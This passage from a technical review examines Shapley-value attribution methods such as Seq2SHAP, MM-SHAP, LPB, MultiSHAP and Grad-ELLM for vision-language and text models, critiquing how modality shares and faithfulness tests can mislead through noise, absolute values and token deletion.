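Seq2SHAP is 187 times as fast as the reference. The correlations, from 64 and 84 examples, are impressive, especially on POPE, which was not in the explainer's training data. But they are correlations of the summary score, which depends only on the average scores of the text players and the image players. If the explainer swapped the scores of the words "colour" and "banana", the summary would stay the same. Training also optimised this summary directly. The table is therefore good evidence that Seq2SHAP is a fast way to compute the summary, but weak evidence that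 any particular heat map is accurate.

The closest thing to a test of individual scores is a check of the symmetry axiom. In 32 examples, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found 38 pairs of players that had nearly the same effect in every coalition they tried. The scores within a pair should be nearly equal, but they differed by 0.19 standard deviations with Seq2SHAP and by 0.41 with KernelSHAP. Seq2SHAP's smaller difference may mean only that its scores are smoother, since a network that gave similar scores to all players would also pass. The KernelSHAP figure suggests that even 1,500 coalitions leave considerable noise in the score of a single token.

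#### What the training costs

The explainer in the table was trained on about 9,800 examples, so building the cache took about five million runs of the vision-language model. At the speed in the table, those runs would take around 22 hours on one graphics processor. Training the explainer as FastSHAP does, with new coalitions on each pass through the training data, would have taken far longer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues report a saving of about 90-fold, but their formula gives nearly 250-fold for 250 passes.

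Seq2SHAP saves more computation than building its cache required after about 3,300 answers when compared with KernelSHAP at 1,500 coalitions. The figure rises to about 25,000 answers when compared with KernelSHAP at 200 coalitions, which was slightly more accurate on the summary score. Someone explaining a few hundred answers would do better to sample fewer coalitions. Seq2SHAP suits applications that need scores constantly, such as checking every answer of a deployed system.

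Each explainer also works for only one model and one value function. The cached results also work for a new value function if it uses the same answer probabilities, but a new model needs a new cache. In all the experiments, the answers were "yes" or "no", or "true" or "false". For most models, the software shrank images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. For written responses, the explainer would have to output a score for every pair of an input token and a response token, and nobody has yet trained Seq2SHAP to do that.

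## Measuring how much a model uses the image and how much the text

The scores in a heat map describe one answer. Researchers also total the image scores and the text scores separately to measure how much a model relies on pictures in general. A model that answers mostly from the wording of the question may do well on a benchmark but still get a banana's color wrong when the photograph shows a green one.

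An older way to measure how much a model uses the image is to remove it and see how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank, who developed MM-SHAP as an alternative, point out that this test fails when the model's original answer is wrong. Removing the image then can't lower its accuracy, even if the model used the image and misread it. The test also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably reject it without the photograph too, so it seems not to have used the photograph. Of two earlier studies based on accuracy, one found that models relied more on text and the other that they relied more on images.

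### MM-SHAP

MM-SHAP starts from the Shapley values of all the words and image patches for whatever the model answered, right or wrong. It adds up their absolute values within each modality and takes shares:

Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text players

Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over the image players

text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

In the banana example, the image region scored 0.483 and the two words scored 0.283 and 0.033, so the text share is 0.317 / 0.80, or 40%, and the image share is the remaining 60%. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs of the scores because they want to know whether the model used a patch at all, and a patch that lowers the probability of an answer still affects it.

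The experiments, published in 2023, covered three kinds of encoder. The models scored how well images matched their own captions, randomly chosen captions, and captions from VALSE, a benchmark of fine-grained language skills. The table gives the text shares in percent.

| Model | Matching captions | Random captions | VALSE, correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 |
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 | 41.9 |
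| ALBEF, four versions | 56.6–64.1 | 54.3–62.8 | 56.0–62.4 |

CLIP used the image and text about equally, while LXMERT relied more on the image and ALBEF more on the text. LXMERT's text share rose by 27 points when the caption no longer matched the picture, so the share depends on the kind of input as well as the model. Even within one experiment, it varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

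On VALSE, the text share had almost no correlation with accuracy, typically about 0.02. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that the two measure different things. They may be right, but pure noise would also be uncorrelated with accuracy.

#### What absolute values do to noise

Noise is a concern because taking absolute values makes it count as contribution. If the estimate for a patch with no effect is 0.01 too high in one run and 0.01 too low in the next, the signed scores average to zero, but the absolute scores average to 0.01. Suppose four words each have a true score of 0.1, 36 patches have no effect, and every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The patches then get an average absolute score of 0.008 each, or 0.29 in total, and the text share falls from 100% to about 58%.

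Parcalabescu and Frank sampled only 2p + 1 coalitions for p players, and they argue that the errors average out over a dataset. This holds for signed scores but not for absolute ones. Since they also match the number of patches to the length of the text, pure noise would produce a text share of about 50%, which is what they found for CLIP. CLIP may well be balanced, because it processes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end, but the 50% figure alone doesn't show this. If the noise is of similar size in both modalities, it can't explain shares far from 50%, and the true shares would be even further from 50% than the measured ones.

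Absolute values can also make a harmful input look useful. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) treats video, audio and text as three players and uses a model's accuracy as the value function. For Gemini 2.0 on synthetic data, the Shapley values were 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text, so audio lowered accuracy. With absolute values, audio would get a 43% share, almost as much as text. The benchmark's tables leave out percentage shares whenever a value is negative.

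### Models that write their answers

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to decoders. Each input player j now gets one score per output token t. The sizes of these scores vary a great deal between tokens. The researchers therefore rescale them and then average over the T tokens of the output:

rⱼ(t) = φⱼ(t) / Σᵢ |φᵢ(t)|

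cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼ(t)

They take the absolute values of cⱼ only after averaging, so positive and negative effects on different tokens can cancel. Here is an output of two tokens with one patch and one word as players:

| Player | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Word | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |

The patch accounts for 40% of the contributions to each token, yet the text share of the whole output is 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a text share of 60%. The rescaling also gives every output token the same weight, so a word like "is", which the input may barely affect, counts as much as "green". Parcalabescu and Frank defend averaging by saying that they expect all output tokens to be equally important, but they say they can't be certain that it is the best choice. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the same approach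 to speech recognition from sound and lip movements, computes a table with a score for every pair of input feature and output token, which shows effects that an average would cancel.

#### Text shares when answering and explaining

The decoder study tested four models with 7 billion parameters each, released in 2023 or 2024, on 100 samples per dataset. The models answered questions and explained their answers, either after answering or by reasoning step by step beforehand. The text shares on VQA, a collection of questions about photographs, were as follows, in percent.

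| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

Across all datasets, the text share was 1 to 30 points lower for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the drop is larger for step-by-step reasoning, but it was slightly smaller for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on VQA. Reasoning before answering also made three of the models much less accurate on VQA, with BakLLaVA's accuracy falling from 72% to 31%.

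The text shares for answers are much higher than those for encoders, but part of this gap may come from the setup. An encoder outputs a matching score that always depends on both inputs. A decoder's next token depends on the prompt for the kind of answer expected, and every word of the prompt is a player. Words that tell the model to choose between "A" and "B" therefore add to the text share, but this doesn't indicate that the model is ignoring the image.

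The text shares also changed little on GQA balanced, a version of the GQA question set in which the wording gives weaker clues to the answer. They were at most 4 points lower than on ordinary GQA, although accuracy was 10 to 23 points lower. If the text share mainly reflected guessing from the wording, it would probably have changed more.

The lower text shares for explanations may be real, since a description of the evidence should draw on the image. They could also result from positive and negative scores cancelling out. An explanation has more tokens than an answer, and if the words' scores change sign from token to token more often than the patches' scores do, averaging shrinks the text total more. Parcalabescu and Frank reply that longer outputs are not the cause because their method keeps the text and image inputs similar in length. This balances the number of players but doesn't address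 the averaging over output tokens. Recomputing the shares with absolute values taken before averaging would help settle the question.

#### CC-SHAP

The same study uses the averages cⱼ to check whether a model's explanation depends on the same inputs as its answer. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the list of cⱼ for the answer and the list for the explanation. It equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites.

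For explanations given after the answer on VQA, the scores were 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.22 for BakLLaVA, 0.12 for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. On the multiple-choice questions of VALSE, mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12 and the other three between −0.04 and −0.06. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than text-only language models. However, scores around −0.05 are close enough to zero to indicate unrelated lists rather than opposed ones, and sampling noise in the Shapley values also pushes the similarity toward zero.

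Older consistency tests change the input and check whether the answer changes. On VQA, three of these tests gave every model they covered a consistency score of 100%, and another gave every model 0%, because it is hard to automate the check that two freely worded answers mean the same thing. CC-SHAP avoids that problem but takes 7 to 25 minutes per example on one graphics processor.

It is less clear what a good score would be. In one example from the paper, a model answers that the paint on a street is yellow and explains that this is due to construction. The answer should depend on the paint and the explanation on whatever in the picture suggests construction, so low similarity would be appropriate. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that nobody can say exactly what the contributions should be, and they call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, not of faithfulness.

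### Total shares and per-feature shares in video

A video can provide far more players than a photograph, so how the scores are added up matters more. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) tested six models on 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They treated whole frames and individual words as players, grouped into the video, the question and the answer options. They used the logit of the correct option as the value function and sampled 5,000 coalitions per question.

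They report two shares for each group. The total share works like MM-SHAP, with three groups instead of two. The per-feature share first divides each group's total by its number of players:

M_V = (1/n_V) Σ |φᵢ| over the n_V frames

per-feature share of video = M_V / (M_V + M_Q + M_A)

M_Q and M_A are the same averages for the question and the answer options. The results below are for EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute first-person videos. The last column shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when Pollard and Wray blanked the whole video.

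| Model | Frames | Total share of video | Per-feature share of video | Accuracy lost without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 0 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 14 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 18 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 26 |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 10 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 26 |

VideoLLaMA3 has the highest total share of video but one of the lowest per-feature shares. FrozenBiLM has the lowest total share but a per-feature share more than twice VideoLLaMA3's, even though it did no worse without the video. Its accuracy was 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Which of the two models appears to use the video more therefore depends on which column one reads.

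Pollard and Wray introduced the per-feature share to keep long inputs from dominating, but it overcorrects. If the software samples twice as many frames from the same video, neighbouring frames look nearly identical and split the same credit. The average credit per frame then halves, although the model uses the video as much as before. The total share instead favours long inputs, because noise in 180 frame scores adds up to much more than noise in ten.

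The frame scores may be noisy. Nearly identical frames often had very different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. When Pollard and Wray asked Gemini to rank the frames by importance, its rankings barely correlated with those from the Shapley values. They conclude that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but noisy scores would produce the same result. They chose 5,000 coalitions by measuring the error on one question with FrozenBiLM, which reads only ten frames, so the check is weak evidence for models that read 180.

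#### Adding answer options

The finding about the questions is better supported. On EgoSchema, the question's total share was 13% to 18% for the four newest models, compared with 56% to 75% for the answer options. Removing the question lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and four of the six models did slightly better without it. The models could evidently match the options to the video, or to each other, without the question.

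Pollard and Wray then made the task harder by adding 5 to 20 wrong options taken from other questions. The per-feature shares of the video and the question rose, and that of the options fell. Part of this change is arithmetic, because more options mean more words, which lowers the average score per word. The removal tests are more informative. With ten extra options, VideoLLaMA3 lost 40 points on EgoSchema when the video was blanked, compared with 26 without them. On LVBench, which has videos of about an hour, the loss from blanking the video fell from 20 points to 15, while the loss from removing the question rose from 8 to 18. The extra options therefore made the model depend more on the video in EgoSchema and more on the question in LVBench.

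### How dividing the image changes its share

The number of players affects the Shapley values, even when the calculations are exact and no scores are negative. If a model needs both the photograph and one word of the question, with a value of 1 when it has both and 0 otherwise, the image's share depends on how the software divides the photograph.

| Players in the photograph | What the model needs besides the word | Image share |
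|---|---|---|
| One region | The region | 50% |
| Four patches | All four | 80% |
| Four patches | Any one | 20% |
| 36 patches | Any one | 3% |

When any one patch is enough, a patch adds something only if it enters after the word and before every other patch. The word must therefore enter first, which happens in one order out of five with four patches and one out of 37 with 36 patches, and the word gets the credit in all other orders.

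The decoder study used 36 patches for most samples and reported a text share of 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on VQA. With that many patches, a model that can't answer at all without the picture could still have this text share. Real photographs are seldom so redundant that any single patch is enough, but a banana or a dog often covers several patches, and a few of them may be enough to recognise it. Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the number of words to make the division fair, but this doesn't correct for the redundancy. High text shares are consistent with models neglecting pictures, but don't prove that they do.

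### The Language Prior Bias metric

Shares without signs also can't distinguish a word that supports the language prior from one that opposes it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues designed their Language Prior Bias metric, LPB, to make that distinction. Let p_LM be the model's answer probabilities from the text alone, p_S its probabilities with coalition S, and p_∅ its probabilities with every player removed. The value function is

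v(S) = KL(p_LM ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_LM ‖ p_S)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A positive score again marks a pull toward the language prior, and a negative score a pull away from it.

The main test set, VLind-Bench-LP, pairs statements with pictures that contradict common sense. One statement is that drones were not used in the Revolutionary War. From the text alone a model answers "true", but in the world of the picture the statement is false. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, 0.5 from the picture alone, 0.5 with neither and 0.1 with both. With the text and the picture as two players, the values are:

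| Coalition | none | text | picture | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | −1.39 |

The Shapley values are −0.51 for the text and −0.88 for the picture. The text gets a negative score even though the model, given only the text, produces the answer that the metric treats as the prior. This is because the model needs both the statement and the picture to detect the contradiction, and the Shapley value splits the credit for that joint effect between them. If the model had ignored the picture and answered "true" with probability 0.9, the text would have scored +0.37 and the picture 0.

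LPB combines the average score of the text players, φ̄_T, with that of the image players, φ̄_V:

LPB = φ̄_T − [ln(1 + exp(−φ̄_V)) − ln 2]

High values indicate reliance on the prior. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues intend the term in brackets to give credit only to images that override the prior. They compared it with a version that does this strictly, and the two differed by 0.009 on average. By the formula, this implies a typical image average of about 0.02 in size. By comparison, the gap in LPB between right and wrong answers averages 0.30 across their nine models, so LPB probably consists almost entirely of the text average. LPB still depends on the image, but mainly through joint effects like the one in the example.

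#### What it predicts

Across nine models and 7,578 answers on VLind-Bench-LP, LPB had a Spearman correlation of −0.568 with correctness. When the researchers sorted the answers by LPB into ten equal bins, accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest bin to 15% in the highest. The AUROC was 0.835, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

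These figures pool scores from different models, which Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues say are not directly comparable because the scale of the KL divergence differs between models. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 and was significant in all nine, so the relationship doesn't depend on the pooling.

The benchmark's design explains much of this result. The text-only answer is usually wrong, and the only options are "true" and "false", so a model that departs from its text-only answer is usually right. A simpler measure, the divergence between the text-only answer and the full answer, would presumably predict errors too. It needs two model runs and no Shapley values, but the paper doesn't compare LPB with it. On more ordinary yes-or-no questions, from POPE and VQAv2, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.631 and 0.640.

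Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected the weaker results because errors on those datasets have many other causes. They also warn that LPB is meaningful only when the answer requires the picture. A high LPB is appropriate for a question such as what colour people associate with stop signs. In another experiment that supports this restriction, they replaced the text-only answer in the value function with the correct answer, which requires labelled data. This made almost no difference on validation questions from VLind-Bench-LP, with an AUROC of 0.990 against 0.991. On validation questions from POPE, where the prior is often right, the labelled version reached 0.957.

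#### Training against it

The researchers also used LPB as a penalty in training. They fine-tuned eight models on 6,000 yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, adding ten times the LPB to the usual loss. To limit the computation, they treated the image and the text as two players, which takes four model runs per example. Accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP was on average 4.5 points higher than after the same training without the penalty. Seven models gained 2.2 to 7.9 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 0.4.

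The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the penalty changed the models' behaviour, and the gain carried over to a different dataset. But the penalty favours answers that differ from the text-only answer, and so does VLind-Bench-LP. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary questions after training, so it is unclear whether the models learned to use the images more or only to contradict common sense more often.

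A second use has the same limitation. For each of 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly, the researchers searched through short instructions and kept the one with the lowest LPB, as estimated by Seq2SHAP. One of the selected instructions was "Adopt an evidence-checker mindset and answer from the image alone". The search corrected 113 answers, or 30%, compared with seven for a neutral instruction. However, each question had only two options, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it, and the researchers didn't run the search on questions the model had answered correctly.

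#### Does the removal rule matter?

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested their metric more thoroughly than most. On 100 POPE questions, they replaced their usual rule of blocking attention with five others, including blurring and black pixels. The ranking of the answers by LPB hardly changed (correlations were at least 0.947), but the scores themselves did. Wrong answers had an average LPB of +0.18 with blocked attention and −0.15 with black pixels, so the same errors would seem to follow the prior under one rule and depart from it under the other. LPB is therefore safer for ranking answers than for judging a single answer by whether its score is positive. In a clinical study, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), two definitions of an absent input also gave different modality scores for one of the study's ways of filling in missing data.

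The ranking was equally robust to how the image was divided, with correlations between 0.987 and 0.991 as the number of image players varied from 12 to about 71. This is reassuring for LPB but doesn't apply to MM-SHAP's shares, which depend directly on the image total.

### Effects that need both the image and the text

A single share hides joint effects. In the banana example, let the two words form one text player. The image alone is worth 0.30, the text alone 0.10 and both together 0.80. The interaction is the part that neither produces alone:

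v(image, text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(∅) = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.40

Half of the total effect therefore requires both. The Shapley values, 0.50 for the image and 0.30 for the text, don't reveal this.

Reporting the interaction separately takes little compute when the players are whole modalities. *SHAPE* (2022) was an early example, with accuracy as the value function and a separate score for cooperation between modalities. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) also reports the interaction separately, for captions of videos with sound. It keeps the caption fixed and measures its words with both inputs, with each alone and with neither. These four conditions give exact Shapley values for two players, so there is no sampling noise and the number of patches or frames can't affect the result. This seems a better default than adding up patch scores for measuring how much a model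 uses the image, although it can't show which patches or words were involved.

#### MultiSHAP

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, measure interactions between individual words and patches. For patch i, word j and a coalition S that contains neither, they compute

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and take a weighted sum over all such coalitions:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (2 (d − 1)!) ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

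where d is the number of players. For the banana region and the word "colour", Δ is 0.30 when S is empty and 0.40 when S contains "banana". With three players each weight is 1/4, so Φ = 0.175. For the region and the word "banana", Φ is only 0.025. The result for a whole question is a table with one row per patch and one column per word, which Wang and Wang estimate from 128 random coalitions.

Their examples show what such a table can add. A model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white. The word "white" had negative interactions with the white dog, which on its own would have supported "yes". Another model, asked for the colour of a bottle top in a refrigerator, answered "orange" instead of "white". The strongest positive interactions were with colourful objects lower down in the refrigerator. These interactions point to a likely source of the error more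 precisely than a text share could.

However, a negative interaction can mean either that a word and a patch conflict or that they are redundant. If either one alone raises the value from 0 to 0.8, and both together also raise it to 0.8, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8, even though both support the answer.

Wang and Wang also summarise each table by its synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of all absolute interactions. Noise is a problem here too, because random numbers centred on zero would give a ratio of about 0.5. The average ratios were 0.515 for general questions about photographs, 0.517 for diagnoses of rare diseases from photographs of faces, and 0.537 and 0.558 for two sets of captions. In the four general examples they describe in detail, the ratio did not separate the right answers (0.57 and 0.41) from the wrong ones (0.62 and 0.42).

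A comparison of three genetic conditions is more promising. The average ratio was 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has highly distinctive facial features; 0.59 for Noonan syndrome, whose features vary more; and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, which affects the face least. This is the order one would expect if the ratio measured how much the model gained from combining the photograph with the question. But three numbers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the conditions may differ in other ways that affect the ratio.

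## Faithfulness tests on models that read and write text

Image and text shares are only informative if the scores behind them reflect what the model relied on. Researchers usually check this by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and seeing whether the output changes more than when they remove other parts. For a written response, they measure the change either by rescoring the original response on the altered input or by having the model write a new one.

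### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a model reads four sentences and concludes that a banana isn't ripe:

- A: The banana is green.
- B: Green bananas are unripe.
- C: The banana came from Ecuador.
- D: It weighs 120 grams.

Suppose the probability of this answer is 0.9 if the text includes both A and B, 0.6 if it includes A but not B, 0.4 if it includes B but not A, and 0.2 if it includes neither. C and D don't affect the probability.

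A deletion test removes the sentences one at a time, from highest to lowest score, and records the probability after each removal. An insertion test starts with an empty text and restores the sentences in the same order. Here are both tests for two attribution methods, one that ranks the sentences A, B, C, D and one that ranks them C, A, D, B.

| Ranking | Test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
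|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| A, B, C, D | Insertion | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| C, A, D, B | Deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| C, A, D, B | Insertion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A good ranking makes the probability fall early in the deletion test, which gives a small area, and rise early in the insertion test, which gives a large one. Some papers instead report the average fall, for which higher is better. MExGen's automated tests were deletion tests that stopped at 20% of the text.

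Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single set T of top-scoring parts:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without T)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(T)

With the top two sentences as T, the first method has a comprehensiveness of 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0, and the second has 0.5 and 0.3. High comprehensiveness means that the model needed T, and a sufficiency near zero means that T was almost enough on its own. (Other papers define sufficiency as how much of the output T preserves, so that higher is better.)

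These tests depend only on how a method orders the parts. Infidelity also checks the sizes of the scores. It removes random sets of parts, sums the scores in each set, and averages the squared difference between this sum and the resulting fall in v.

The area under a deletion curve doesn't mean much by itself, because the best possible area depends on how the model uses its input. If either A or B were enough to keep the probability at 0.9, removing the first of them wouldn't change the probability, and the best possible deletion area would be 0.46 instead of 0.34. Researchers therefore need to compare methods on the same inputs, preferably with random scores as a baseline.

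### Damage or lost evidence

Deleting "green" from sentence A leaves "The banana is", which almost never occurs as a complete sentence in training data. If the model's confidence then drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unfamiliar input. Suppose deleting a word from C lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 only because the remaining text was unfamiliar. The test would then score a method higher for ranking that word first, even though the banana's origin has nothing to do with its ripeness.

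The damage from deleting words can also affect the attribution scores themselves. *Double Trouble* (2021), a paper on text classifiers, points out that LIME removes half of the tokens on average and often leaves text with large grammatical errors. If an attribution method and a test both delete words, the method's scores will predict the damage the test measures, so the two will agree whether or not the scores reflect the evidence the model used.

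Removing whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but can leave a "he" or an "it" that refers to nothing. Another remedy is to replace words instead of deleting them. *Double Trouble* uses BERT, a model that predicts missing words, to fill the gaps. ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan published in 2024, does something similar for text generators. It repeatedly swaps some of the input tokens for plausible alternatives from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and measures how far the probability of the next token falls. The text stays readable, but if "yellow" replaces "green", the fall reflects the effect of contrary evidence as well as the loss of the original word.

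#### Averaging over every replacement

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take replacement as far as it can go. Their score for token i of a prompt x with response y is

Aᵢ = log p(y | x) − log Σ p(w | rest of x) × p(y | x with w at position i)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The weights p(w | rest of x) are the model's own probabilities for what belongs in the gap, which Bayes' rule recovers from its next-token probabilities. This is leave-one-out with an average over replacements as its removal rule. It requires evaluating the response once for every vocabulary token at every position in the prompt, so it uses a great deal of computation.

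A score can be negative if the model's response would have been more likely with other words in the prompt. For example, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top-ranked replacement was part of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered 1997 in a coherent sentence. This is only one example, but it tests a score by changing the input and checking the actual response.

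Shilpika and colleagues then compared their score with five other methods: LIME, ReAGent, occlusion (removing or masking parts of the input), Input×Gradient (which multiplies each gradient by the input embedding) and Gradient SHAP. They ran four tests (deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) on six small language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, using seven prompts and fixed responses. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases.

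This leaves it unclear how Shapley-style methods compare with the new score. The paper shows the results only in charts, with no separate conclusion about Gradient SHAP, and "close" could include many cases in which Gradient SHAP did slightly better. Gradient SHAP is also an unusual Shapley-style method because it averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, much like Integrated Gradients, and never runs the model on coalitions as KernelSHAP does. The deletion test favored the new score, since both replace tokens and track the log-probability of the response. With only seven prompts, a small difference between methods could easily be due to chance.

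### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan also proposed a pair of tests that use the scores themselves as probabilities. If the scores sᵢ lie between 0 and 1, the software keeps the embedding of token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

Δ = (1/√2) × [ Σ (√p(w) − √p′(w))² ]^½

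This distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Let Δ₀ be the distance when all embeddings are zero. The two tests, normalised soft sufficiency and normalised soft comprehensiveness, are

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

To compute Δ_keep, the software keeps each token with probability sᵢ, and to compute Δ_remove, it removes each token with that probability. Higher values are better for both.

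Random sampling avoids a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant words, but the input is still unnatural because an embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word.

The sampling also creates a new problem by favoring methods that assign higher scores overall, as Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method that scores four words 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps 1.2 of them on average, while one that scores them 0.95, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65 keeps 3. The second method usually does better on Soft-NS just because the model sees more of the text. It also has an advantage on Soft-NC because its higher scores remove more words.

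The effect is large in practice. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients got 0.087 to 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat the random scores, keeping 62 words and reaching 0.138.

#### The correction

Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method so that the average score equals a target π:

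(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For the two methods above and a target of 0.5, the first needs α = 0.46, which turns its scores into 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. The second needs α = 2.6, which gives about 0.88, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.33. Both now keep two words on average, and neither ranking has changed. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The result still depends on how a method spreads its scores as well as on their order, since a power can't turn one method's spread into another's.

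They also run the tests in two ways. In the dynamic protocol, the model recomputes its attention for the changed input, so it can shift attention to the remaining words. In the fixed protocol, it reuses the attention weights from the original input, and only the content of the removed words disappears. The dynamic protocol better matches what would happen if the words were missing.

#### Results by method

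Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two datasets with written responses. For the written responses, they ran the test at every fifth token. These are the dynamic results, averaged over both models.

| Method | Sufficiency, all data | Sufficiency, written responses | Comprehensiveness, all data | Comprehensiveness, written responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
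| Attention, last layer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ReAGent | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Random scores | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

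No method wins on sufficiency. Apart from ReAGent, they all beat random scores by a similar margin.

Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the highest average comprehensiveness, but this isn't strong evidence in its favour. Much of its lead comes from one model's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40 and random attributions scored 1.89. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention would be ahead for that model. For the other model, Grad-ELLM leads by only 0.003. Values above 1 are also suspicious, because they mean that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them, which looks more like an effect of damaged text than of lost evidence. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by trying several settings for each model and dataset on the same tests, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

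For written responses, Value Zeroing has the highest comprehensiveness. It resembles the comprehensiveness test because it sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. It took 45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for Grad-ELLM.

On all data, random scores match or beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent for comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan find that most methods outperform random scores only when π is above about 0.5. The experiments don't show whether this is because the model needs a good deal of context before any particular word matters or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order.

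With fixed attention, DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and plain gradients did best on sufficiency, and again no method dominated on comprehensiveness. On Llama-3.1-70B with dynamic attention, raw attention had the best sufficiency score (0.619), and Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness score (0.420, against 0.416 for attention). DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored slightly below random on comprehensiveness.

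Ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the classification datasets separated the methods more clearly. The insertion test counted wrong labels, so a smaller area was better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.142 for DeepLIFT, 0.212 for ReAGent and 0.213 for random scores. Huang and Chan had reduced ReAGent's number of replacements to save time, which may partly explain its poor result. They didn't test a Shapley method.

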